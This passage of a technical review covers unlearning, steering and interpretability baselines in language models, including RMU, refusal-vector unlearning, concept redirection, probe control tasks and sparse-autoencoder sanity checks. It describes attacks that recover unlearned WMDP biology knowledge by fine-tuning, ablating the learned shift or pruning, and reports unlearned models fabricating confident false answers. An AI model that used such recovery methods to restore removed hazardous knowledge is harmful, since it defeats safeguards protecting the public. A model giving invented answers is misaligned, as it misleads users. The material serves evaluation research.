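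So a random target can still cause side effects, which are harder to predict and may change with the seed. With a concept target, the developer at least knows which behaviour to test first.

### Redirecting activations to "I don't know"

Some researchers choose a meaningful target to get a particular side effect. A model unlearned with a random target often writes gibberish or invents an answer when asked about the forgotten subject. It would be more useful for the model to say that it doesn't know.

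Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, collected prompts that models already decline to answer. Some were harmful requests, and others were questions about imaginary countries, creatures and laws. They then computed

r = mean(h_reference) − mean(h_forget)

and trained the output matrix of one MLP to move each forget-set activation from h to h + r, while keeping retain-set activations in place. *TULIP* (2026) writes the same loss with an adjustable coefficient, h + cr. Apart from using the distance instead of its square, this is the addition loss again.

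The important difference is the length of the push. Averaging h + r over the forget set gives exactly mean(h_reference), so the activations end up, on average, where the model's own activations lie when it declines to answer. The later layers can already process activations there. A push nine times as long as the activation, even along a concept vector, may produce activations unlike any the model produces without intervention.

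Shen and colleagues tested LUNAR on invented facts that they had first trained into the models. One dataset, PISTOL, consists of contracts between fictitious companies. Their deviation score is

100√(F² + (1 − R)²),

where F is the word overlap with the correct answers on the forget set and R the overlap on the retain set. Lower is better. In Llama2-7B, LUNAR scored 7.8, while the best of five other unlearning methods scored 22.8. That method, a form of preference training, taught the model to prefer refusals to its original answers. On TOFU, a dataset about fictitious authors, the gap nearly disappeared (14.9 against 15.2).

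LUNAR also did better than the 34.1 scored by a model that had never been trained on the forgotten contracts, even though no method can forget more thoroughly than that. That model lost points because it guessed, for example by giving a plausible date that shared some tokens with the right one. The deviation score therefore partly measures whether a model declines to answer rather than whether it lacks the knowledge.

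The exact meaning of the reference prompts made little difference. When Shen and colleagues removed ordinary facts from three models, harmful and imaginary prompts both reduced the word overlap with the correct answers to zero. The quality of the refusals, measured by their similarity to example phrases, was between 0.63 and 0.71 in every case. These comparisons didn't include a random target, so they don't show how much of the forgetting required a meaningful direction. Probably little of it did, given the results of Dang and colleagues. But there is no reason to expect a random vector to produce coherent refusals.

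*ASRU* (Guang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of loss to models that process images as well as text. The reference prompts paired synthetic faces with private questions about the people shown. After this step the models also refused questions they should have answered, a milder form of what happened to Llama-3-8B. Guang and colleagues had to add a second stage of reinforcement learning, with pairs of similar questions from the forget and retain sets, to teach the models which questions to refuse.

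### Refusals that survive a second question

*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls an unlearned model honest if it admits that it doesn't know and sticks to this when asked again. RMU does badly by that standard. It refused 1.36% of the biology questions in WMDP when they were asked without answer options, while the unmodified model refused 1.85%. In one example, RMU made up a description of a painkiller that had been withdrawn from the market.

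Their method, ReVa, uses RMU's forget loss with a refusal vector r in place of the random one:

E_forget ‖h′ − cr‖².

It is applied after RMU, not in place of it. Gu and colleagues first trained a model to unlearn, using a random target. They then computed r from 20 prompts that this model refused, and trained it again toward r at layers 18 and 25. The second round took about six minutes. The table compares ReVa with training on written refusals. The last column gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions where the model chose the added option "I don't know".

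| Method | Refused (%) | Refused twice (%) | Chose "I don't know" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1.85 | 1.53 | 3.30 |
| RMU | 1.36 | 0.19 | 8.79 |
| RMU, then written refusals | 63.41 | 26.17 | 19.26 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86 | 45.42 | 7.18 |

Both additions made the model refuse most questions. With ReVa, the model maintained about 75% of its refusals when asked if it was really sure, compared with 41% after training on written refusals. A target in activation space apparently changed more than the first few words of the answer. But the effect did not extend to multiple-choice questions, where the ReVa model chose "I don't know" less often than the RMU model. If the model had become generally aware of its own ignorance, one would expect this to show there too.

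On other material, the ReVa model endorsed its own answers slightly more often than the RMU model (91.0% against 89.6%) and scored much higher on resisting misleading examples in the prompt (71.4 against 51.6). Neither measure counts how often a model refuses harmless requests, which is the first thing to check in any method with a refusal target, given what happened with Llama-3-8B.

### Swapping one concept for another

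A meaningful target can be a concept instead of a behaviour. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) made models forget a famous person by redirecting the person's name to another concept. Their method, Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR), could make a model treat "Stephen King" as if it meant "Donald Trump".

ROCR edits one MLP matrix directly, without training. Let k be the MLP's internal activation at the last token of the name, averaged over five sentences, and let m be the output that the matrix normally computes from k. ROCR changes the matrix so that k leads approximately to

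m + (h_new − h_old),

where h_old and h_new are the average activations for the two concepts. A projection restricts the change to directions that ordinary text hardly uses, which Ye and colleagues estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia entries. After this one-time preparation, each edit takes 21 seconds.

Ye and colleagues tested knowledge about 200 well-known people, asking for the same knowledge in several forms. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, that Llama3-8B assigned to the correct answer. For comparison, it includes Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which trains a model to make the forget-set text less likely.

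| Form of the question | Before | NPO | ROCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 46.1 | 24.5 | 13.1 |
| Fill in the blank | 77.5 | 36.1 | 31.3 |
| Multiple choice | 71.5 | 57.5 | 54.0 |
| Answer spelled letter by letter | 42.5 | 35.1 | 30.3 |

ROCR suppressed the knowledge more strongly than NPO in all four forms and disturbed facts about other people less. On short answers about people the model should remember, the probability fell only from 58.9% to 56.8%. However, much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge remained accessible, since the probability on multiple-choice questions was still 54%.

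Ye and colleagues then changed only the target. One variant replaced h_new with Gaussian noise of the same norm as the activation for the name. Another used a vector optimised to make the model refuse. The original and both variants clearly lowered the probability of correct answers. Noise was slightly less effective than the other two targets. The refusal target was the most effective on direct questions, but its effect varied more between question forms. More famous replacements worked a little better than obscure ones, perhaps because the model has more knowledge about them to put in place of the original.

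This agrees with Dang and colleagues' results for addition, although the method is very different and the noise has a matched norm. A meaningful target improves forgetting a little, but it has a much greater effect on what the model says instead. When asked about Stephen King's first novel, the model redirected to Trump named *The Art of the Deal*. The answer is fluent but false, and a reader who didn't know better might believe it. Gu and colleagues argue that such substitutes are more misleading than an admission of ignorance. By the same reasoning, they can be worse than gibberish, because readers can tell that gibberish isn't an answer.

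### Coherent text at a price

Dang and colleagues had another language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, compare pairs of answers from their unlearned models, judging only whether the text was grammatical and meaningful, not whether it was true. Models trained toward a concept vector often wrote better text than models trained toward a random one on WMDP questions, but often worse text on MMLU questions, which unlearning should not have affected.

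Dang and colleagues suggest that the concept vector is entangled with concepts that ordinary questions also involve, so training disturbs both. A random vector overlaps only slightly with each of these concepts. If they are right, the property that makes a concept target produce readable text on the forget set also causes the damage elsewhere, and better estimates of the vector would not entirely remove that damage.

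### Whether the target affects recovery

All these comparisons measure a model's output in normal use. Dang and colleagues also tried to recover the unlearned knowledge. The table shows Zephyr's percentage accuracy on WMDP's biology questions after unlearning by addition. The unmodified model scored 63.9%.

| Target | No attack | Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set texts | Deleting the learned shift | Pruning weights |
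|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.8 | 59.0 | 62.8 | 57.2 |
| Truthfulness | 29.7 | 25.3 | 62.8 | 56.1 |
| Positive sentiment | 26.5 | 29.1 | 63.8 | 49.9 |
| Refusal | 26.2 | 44.8 | 62.5 | 47.6 |

In the third attack, the attacker measures the average difference between the unlearned model's activations and the original model's, and ablates that direction. This restored nearly all the unlearned knowledge for every target. This is expected, because the loss trains the model to add a single vector and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. RMU's junk direction has the same weakness. A meaningful target thus did not make the model erase any more knowledge than a random one.

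Fine-tuning on five texts from the forget set undid most of the unlearning with a random target but had much less effect with the concept targets. Five texts about cybersecurity gave a similar pattern. Damage to the model may explain part of this resistance, since the truthfulness model's MMLU score fell from 54.9% to 47.4% during fine-tuning on the biology texts. Dang and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on somewhat larger samples fully recovered the knowledge.

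LUNAR's apparent resistance to a similar but weaker attack on its shift is poor evidence that redirecting a model toward "I don't know" removes knowledge from the model. Shen and colleagues subtracted r, the shift used as the training target, from the activations of the unlearned models. Word overlap with the forgotten answers stayed at zero in two models and reached only 0.16 in the third. But they note that training does not reach its target exactly, and an attacker who also has the original model can measure the shift that actually occurred, as Dang and colleagues did.

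## Random labels and random dictionaries as baselines

Researchers also use randomness to check whether a method works for the reason they give. When a method is said to work because it found something meaningful, such as a direction for truthfulness or a dictionary of a model's concepts, they can replace that part with a random one, leave everything else unchanged and measure the score again. If the score barely changes, the original score isn't good evidence that the method found anything meaningful.

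Such a result shows that the score does not depend on the original part's meaning, but the part may still be meaningful. The result also depends on what else the method can learn. CLAS worked with random directions because its trained strengths carried the information about the task, and several of the baselines below also have a trained part.

### Random labels for probes

A probe can score well because the activations encode a property, or because the probe has learned the task from its training examples. To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a second task with random labels. They used ELMo, an early language model, and part-of-speech tagging, where a probe assigns each word one of 45 tags such as "noun". In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs, so a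 probe can learn the tags only by memorising each word's tag.

They call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is only 0.1 points better than the linear one on real tags, but 21.6 points better on random tags. Because the large probe can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. On a second task, finding the word each word grammatically depends on, a probe of this kind did slightly better with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

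The linear probe's 71.2% accuracy on the control task measures how well it can memorise, not how much it memorised on the real task, so selectivity is not the share of the probe's accuracy that comes from grammar. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that the two tasks require different things of a model. The word "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but its tag never changes in the control task, so the best possible model for that task only memorises.

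Accuracy on random labels also depends on the activations. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a model with random weights, accuracy dropped substantially. This makes sense because each word always gets the same random tag, and the activations encode which word it is. Hewitt and Liang found higher selectivity in ELMo's second layer (31.4) than in its first (26.0), even though accuracy on real tags was 0.6 points lower in the second. They suggest that probes may be able to identify the word more easily from the first layer.

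### What the shuffling leaves intact

More recent probing studies often shuffle the real labels instead of inventing a fixed label for each word. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swapped whole label sequences between inputs for models trained on formal tasks such as sequence parity and nested brackets. Probes trained on the shuffled labels scored within about 0.2 percentage points of the accuracy available from position alone, while those trained on the real labels reached 94% to 100%.

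After a full shuffle, even a very powerful probe should score at the baseline, because nothing it memorises about its training examples helps with new ones. A score above the baseline would point to a mistake such as overlap between the training and test data. The low control scores are therefore not evidence that these probes have little capacity to memorise. In Hewitt and Liang's task, by contrast, a word's random tag is the same in training and test sentences, so a probe can raise its test score by memorising the tags.

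A partial shuffle can rule out a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states lead to a correct answer. The success rate varied with a state's position, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. The control shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate the same. The real probes still beat the control probes by 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

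The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That is reasonable if "encodes" means only that a probe can read the property, not that the model uses it.

### Random concepts and shuffled steering vectors

In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors for image classifiers and used random controls to test these directions. To get a vector for stripes, they trained a linear classifier to separate activations on striped images from activations on random ones. They counted how often a small push along this vector raised the score for "zebra" on pictures of zebras. As with random steering vectors, an arbitrary direction can have the same effect on most of the pictures, so they repeated the training with many sets of random images and discarded concepts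 whose scores did not differ significantly from chance. A classifier trained to separate one random set from another gives a "random concept", which shows how extreme a score can be by chance.

The equivalent for a steering vector is a difference of means with shuffled labels, and its distribution is easy to derive. Take n activations with covariance Σ and label a random half of them positive. The mean of n/2 activations has covariance Σ/(n/2) = 2Σ/n. The two means are nearly independent, so their covariances add up:

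Cov(v) ≈ 2Σ/n + 2Σ/n = 4Σ/n.

The average of v is zero, because swapping the halves reverses its sign. Since v sums many small contributions, it is roughly normally distributed. The formula is exact if Σ is the sample covariance of the n activations.

The average squared length of the shuffled-label vector v is 4 tr(Σ)/n, where Σ is the covariance of the activations and n is the number of activations. Wu and colleagues used 144 training texts per concept in AXBENCH. If each text supplied one activation, v would be about √(4/144) = 1/6 as long as the typical distance of an activation from the mean. The real difference of means can be much longer. Once both vectors are scaled to the same length, only the shape of Σ matters, not n.

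That shape makes shuffled labels a harder baseline than a uniform draw. If one direction accounts for 20% of the activations' variance, it also accounts for about 20% of the shuffled vector's squared length. The cosine between that direction and the shuffled vector is then about 0.45, far above what is typical for a uniformly drawn vector. A shuffled-label vector has nearly the same distribution of directions as the covariance-matched random vectors that Lee and Heimersheim used, if both start from the same Σ.

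Concept vectors tend to lie in the same high-variance directions. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, the steering vector's cosines with random directions from the eight most variable dimensions had a standard deviation of 0.338. If those directions were uniformly distributed within the eight dimensions, the average squared cosine is one eighth of the share of the vector's squared length in those dimensions. That share is then 8 × 0.338², or roughly 91%, in 8 of 5,120 dimensions.

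The cosines between the shuffled-label vectors and the real vector had a standard deviation of 0.577. A uniform distribution between −1 and 1 has the same standard deviation, with one in twenty values above 0.9. If the actual cosines were distributed this way, several of the vectors that the real vector had to outperform pointed in nearly the same direction as it did.

Some of this overlap is built in. If the two real classes are equally large and their means differ by Δ, the covariance of all the activations together is

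Σ = Σ_within + ΔΔᵀ/4,

where Σ_within is the covariance within each class. Every shuffled vector therefore contains a random multiple of Δ, typically 1/√n of it, on top of whatever Σ_within contributes. Subtracting each class's mean before shuffling would remove this term. Without that correction, failing to beat shuffled labels is only weak evidence against a concept vector, whereas beating them is stronger evidence for it than beating isotropic vectors.

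The control also has to come from the same method as the real vector. For a probe fitted by ordinary least squares to many more examples than dimensions, shuffled labels give weights with a covariance proportional to Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance of the activations. These weights tend to be largest along the directions in which activations vary least, whereas a difference of means with shuffled labels tends to be largest along the directions in which they vary most.

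A vector that clearly outperforms the shuffled-label baseline may still not represent the concept it is named after, because shuffling breaks every link between the labels and the texts, including accidental ones. The vectors for social norms that partly encoded the letters A, B and C would therefore probably pass this test. Reassigning the letters, as Gao and colleagues did, separates the effect of the letters from that of the norms.

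### Dictionaries with random parts

Sparse autoencoders learn without labels, so they need a different kind of control. An SAE's encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the features' directions:

z = f(W_enc h + b), ĥ = W_dec z + b′.

The function f sets most entries of z to zero. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries. They compared them with three restricted versions:

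- In the frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine which texts activate a feature. The decoder and the activation thresholds learn.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

They used four tests. Explained variance measures how well the SAE rebuilds the activations. For interpretability, one language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and classifies texts with it. Causal editing replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The editing score averages how often the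 targeted fact changes (Paris is now in Japan) and how often other facts stay the same (people there still speak French).

The paper's main claim is that the baselines match full training. The best baseline on each test scores 0.87 against 0.90 for full training on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The table gives averages over three seeds for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, at layer 12. Here, the frozen decoder's directions have the covariance of real activations, while the other two baselines start from isotropic directions.

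| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The soft-frozen decoder is the best baseline for causal editing and the frozen decoder is the best for sparse probing, but each is clearly worse on the other task.

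The word "match" also overstates how close the results are. Korznikov and colleagues tested the differences at two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each version had three seeds, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the versions are equally good.

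### How random the best baseline is

A cosine of 0.8 sounds like a tight restriction, but it leaves a lot of room to learn. Let u be a feature's random starting direction and t any direction at right angles to it. The vector

0.8u + 0.6t

has length 1 and satisfies the restriction, so a soft-frozen direction can reach a cosine of 0.6 with practically any target. By comparison, a strictly random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of 1/48, or about 0.02, with a given target. Even the closest of 73,728 random directions typically reaches only about 0.09. If the soft-frozen SAE starts from that one, it can reach about 0.67.

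Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that a given feature direction lies within the allowed range of any starting point is below 10⁻³¹⁵. Their calculation is correct, but it only rules out reaching the direction exactly. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the target direction has, to first order, 60% of the target's effect per unit of length. The rest of the vector is random and nearly orthogonal to any other concept, so the vector is better described as a noisy learned direction than as a random one.

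Their ablation supports this. They tightened the limit to 0.9 and then to 0.95, which still allows cosines of up to about 0.44 and 0.31 with a target. The causal editing score fell slightly, from 0.728 to 0.712 and then 0.681. With directions frozen at isotropic starting points, it was 0.562. The first 18 degrees of rotation therefore raised the score more than all the further rotation allowed by the original limit.

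The causal editing scores of strictly frozen directions are also less impressive than they look. They ranged from 0.57 to 0.62 in single runs at different sparsity levels, but an edit that changes nothing should already score about 0.5, because it fails on the targeted fact and preserves all the others. One SAE on Llama-3-8B that explained none of the variance scored 0.485. The frozen decoder in the table exceeds 0.5 by only about a quarter as much as the trained SAE does. At layer 19 of Gemma, even fully trained SAEs scored only about 0.51, so their close match with the baselines there is almost uninformative.

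The frozen-decoder model still learns about 170 million encoder weights (73,728 × 2,304), which determine when each feature is active. Interpretability and sparse-probing scores are computed only from these activations, so the frozen encoder is the more relevant control for them. It did worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7 on interpretability. Its sparse-probing score of 0.638 is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance, much as choosing the best layer made random directions look like good detectors.

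Korznikov and colleagues say explicitly that they are criticising the evaluation, not SAEs as such, and the results do not show that SAEs learn nothing. The frozen decoder still exposes a problem for steering, because a feature can get a convincing label from the texts that activate it even when its decoder direction is random. An interpretability score therefore can't show that adding the direction will produce the labelled concept. This may help explain why labels were such poor predictors of which SAE directions weakened refusal.

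The argument for the soft-frozen baseline is that the directions in ordinary SAEs may not move far from their starting points either. In one normal training run, explained variance was 0.82 after 10% of the steps and 0.86 at the end. At the 10% mark, the directions' cosines with their starting points were still concentrated around 0.8. If they stayed there, about 64% of each trained direction's squared length would lie along its random initialisation. But the published cosines stop at 10% of training, and the directions could have moved a lot after that.

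### Tests with known features

Artificial data allow a more direct test, because the researcher knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of these three, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to recover the features. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the common ones.

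This is stronger evidence than the frozen baselines that good reconstruction can coexist with wrong features. But it doesn't show that trained directions are equivalent to random ones. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used a TopK SAE's decoder as the starting point for a slower method of finding features. Starting from the decoder, the score for recovering the true features rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within 5 rounds. Starting from a random dictionary, it began at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach 0.94. Both runs ended at the same optimum, so the SAE had learned something real, but the slower method could find it without the SAE.

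In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each benchmark five times on the same SAE to find the smallest difference between two single runs that exceeds the noise. It was 0.035 for sparse probing with one feature and 0.016 for automated interpretability. By that standard, the headline gap of 0.03 on sparse probing is within the noise, but the gap of 0.03 on interpretability exceeds it. The thresholds come from a different SAE, so they are only a rough guide.

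On artificial data, an SAE's score on sparse probing with one feature had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely its directions matched the true ones. The test is therefore informative, even though a frozen decoder can score well on it. With 16 features the test saturated, and nearly every trained SAE exceeded 99% accuracy on single features that its dictionary was large enough to cover. Two other common benchmarks did worse than the frozen baselines would suggest. At some settings their scores fell during training, so an untrained SAE would have looked better than a trained one.

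Outside language models, the frozen decoder has helped separate the effect of sparsity from that of learned directions. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) trained SAEs on vectors that summarise satellite images. In one dataset, 88% of the features matched at most one of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, while the median entry of the original vectors matched 12. The features of an SAE with a frozen random decoder were just as selective, so the selectivity comes from sparsity. It is also a weak sign of meaning, since most of the features matched no group. But the frozen-decoder SAEs left eight times as much variance unexplained as the trained ones, compared with only about three times as much in the Gemma experiment above.

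A random dictionary is a weak baseline. In AXBENCH, SAEs did worse than difference of means at both detecting concepts and steering, so a user with labelled examples has little reason to prefer SAEs for either task.

### Dictionaries for random networks

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. These copies can't predict text, and nothing they compute reflects training. But features from SAEs trained on the copies often got interpretability scores similar to those from the trained models, particularly in the larger models.

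A further control shows that the structure came from the inputs. Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random input vector every time it occurred, and interpretability fell to near chance. In the random networks, by contrast, the same word always enters as the same vector, and the network turns it into similar activations each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature for that word, and a language model can easily describe it.

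Algebra gives the same result for a single random layer. Suppose the input has the form x = Dz, where z is sparse and the columns of D are feature directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The sparse pattern z is unchanged, and only the directions differ. An SAE trained on Wx can recover features of the text even though W is untrained. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random nonlinear layers make data sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

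The number of different tokens that activate each feature still distinguished the trained models from the random ones. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they became more abstract. In the random models, features continued to respond to only one or a few tokens.

SAE researchers responded to these results mainly by blaming the scoring. In the discussion thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter pointed out that single-token features are the easiest to describe automatically, and that all three examples sampled from the random model were single-token features. Someone else, quoted in the thread, offered to bet that features from random networks are "qualitatively much worse". According to the thread, researchers at Anthropic tried SAEs on a randomised one-layer model in 2023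 and could not make sense of most features that responded to more than one token.

The reply is convincing within its scope, and the token measurements support it. But it also implies that a dictionary of individual words can have a high average interpretability score, which is the main point and all that Heap and colleagues claim. They found a wider gap between random and trained networks in the smallest Pythia models. This fits the earlier one-layer result and suggests that the score becomes less useful in larger models, where researchers most want to rely on it.

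## What the success of random targets implies about how knowledge is represented

Random controls can show that a test is weak, but what they show about the model itself is less clear. Three possible conclusions go beyond the evidence, though the third is partly right. The first is that if many vectors have the same effect, no concept has a direction of its own. The second is that if pushing a model's activations in a random direction makes it forget, its knowledge is diffuse or fragile. The third is that if training can make an arbitrary direction useful, the meaning lies in whatever reads the activations.

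### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behaviour can't single out one steering vector as the right one. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the next-token scores with respect to the activation. To first order, adding αv changes the scores by αJv. Now take a vector v₀ that the later layers ignore, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

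J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv,

and v + v₀ steers just as v does. The same holds for any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that the concept lacks a direction. All these vectors produce the same Jv and differ only by a component that has no effect. Exactly one of them, the shortest, has no such component, and a defender of the linear representation hypothesis could call that one the concept's direction. The argument also gives no reason to expect a random vector to steer the model, because v₀ alone has no effect.

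The argument also requires a v₀ that has no effect on the model for any prompt, and J changes from prompt to prompt. If each prompt made a model sensitive to just 100 new directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, then after 41 prompts every direction would have had an effect on at least one of them. Real prompts surely share some of these directions, so the number of directions that never have an effect has to be measured.

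Venkatesh and Kurapath found that activations on 200 prompts varied noticeably along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. However, 200 prompts can't reveal more than 200 dimensions, and the paper acknowledges that it did not check whether the later layers respond to the same dimensions along which activations vary.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, give a reason to doubt that a model ignores directions orthogonal to a concept. They consider the line from a text's activation to one that expresses the target concept. In their account, which they tested on 100 concepts, components at right angles to this line can help or hinder steering.

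### How long the added vectors were

The main experiment used difference-of-means vectors for five traits, such as formality and truthfulness. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random vectors at right angles to each trait's vector v and compared the results with those of v alone on 100 test prompts. They report Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by their typical spread. By convention, values below 0.2 are negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen. Two independent samples of 100 from the same distribution would differ by about 0.11 on average, so the random vectors had little measurable effect.

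But these random vectors had length 1, while v kept its original length. If activations in these models are about as long as those Gurgurov and colleagues measured in related models, a vector of length 1 is about 8% of the activation's length in Llama and 1% to 1.5% in Qwen. A change that small would be well inside the plateau found in GPT-2, where changes in almost any direction have little effect.

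An appendix contains a fairer test, using random vectors v⊥ with the same length as v. The table shows how far the next-token scores moved when v was added, and how much further they moved when v⊥ was also added.

| Trait | Qwen, v | Qwen, adding v⊥ | Llama, v | Llama, adding v⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 119.1 | 64.4 |
| Sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 87.7 | 61.8 |
| Truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 206.0 | 121.3 |
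| Politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 116.9 | 98.7 |
| Agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 120.0 | 85.0 |

The random vector v⊥ moved Qwen's scores 85% to 105% as far as v did, and Llama's 54% to 84% as far. If v⊥ had little effect on the models, its columns would be close to zero.

Venkatesh and Kurapath nevertheless count this as support, because the shift from v⊥ was only 0.47 to 0.73 times the distance between steering with v and steering with a random vector r of the same length. But those two interventions differ by v − r, which is about √2 times as long as v⊥. If all directions were equally effective, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. The ratios in Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73. They were lower in Llama, where v moved the scores more than a random vector of its length did, which suggests that v was special in that model.

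Another experiment compared v with the first principal component, the direction along which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two had a cosine of −0.54, yet d was only 0.19. This would be remarkable if both vectors strongly affected sentiment, but the result would be the same if neither had any effect. The cosine's negative sign means little, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and reversing it would give 0.54.

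The paper plots trait scores for steering strengths from 0 to 3 but gives no effect size for v against the unsteered model. The only numbers for that comparison are the shifts in the table, which show that v changed the model's predictions but not that it changed the trait.

Hsu and colleagues' fine-tuned directions are better evidence that different vectors can produce the same behaviour, because they were nearly at right angles to the concept directions. But a concept direction can still be one of several causes of a behaviour inside a network.

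### Blocked access and erased storage

When pushing a model's activations toward a random target makes it forget something, the knowledge may remain in the weights, with the push only preventing the later layers from using it. The forgetting alone therefore does not show that the knowledge is spread thinly or easily destroyed.

Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, split RMU's forget loss into two parts. For m activations z₁, …, z_m with mean z̄,

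(1/m) Σ‖z_j − cu‖² = ‖z̄ − cu‖² + (1/m) Σ‖z_j − z̄‖².

The first part moves the average activation to the target. The second pulls all the activations together and does not contain u. If both parts reach zero, the activations collapse to a single point, whatever the target. Shkabrii and colleagues also prove that a small RMU loss implies little statistical dependence between the activations and the next token, for any u and c.

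This explains why the target can be arbitrary and why the forgetting is poor evidence about how knowledge is stored. A bottleneck at one layer blocks any knowledge that has to pass through it, whether that knowledge is concentrated or diffuse, fragile or robust.

In practice the activations don't fully collapse. Adding RMU's random direction lowers only the first part of the loss and leaves the differences between activations intact. Because RMU trains only three layers, the other 29 in a 32-layer model keep their original weights and any facts stored in them.

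### Tests on models with a known history

Researchers use probes and relearning speed to tell whether a fact has been erased from a model or is still stored but inaccessible. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, checked whether these tests work on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base. He taught them the birthplaces of invented people and then tried to make them forget 48 of these facts. For comparison, he trained some models that never saw the 48 facts and others that learned to suppress them while their lower layers stayed frozen, which guaranteed that the facts were still present in those layers.

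The models with frozen facts answered questions as badly as models that had never learned those facts, so their answers alone could hardly be used to tell the two groups apart (AUROC 0.51 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance). Three internal tests distinguished them better: probes, relearning, and the logit lens, which converts an inner layer's activation directly into next-token scores. The table gives each test's AUROC for distinguishing a model from one that was never taught the facts. NPO is the method that makes forget-set text less likely.

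| Model (Qwen3) | Probe, last layer | Logit lens, middle layers | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts frozen in lower layers | 0.83 to 0.88 | 0.88 to 0.99 | 0.65 to 0.80 |
| NPO | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.58 to 0.61 |
| RMU | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

(The relearning range in the first row also covers GPT-2.)

RMU appeared to have erased the facts when tested with the probe, but not when tested by relearning. In the relearning test, Kaleem fine-tuned each model on facts about half of the people targeted for forgetting and measured how much its accuracy improved on the other half. The people were invented, and one person's birthplace gives no clue to another's. If a model improved more than one that had never been taught the facts, the extra improvement must have come from something the model had kept.

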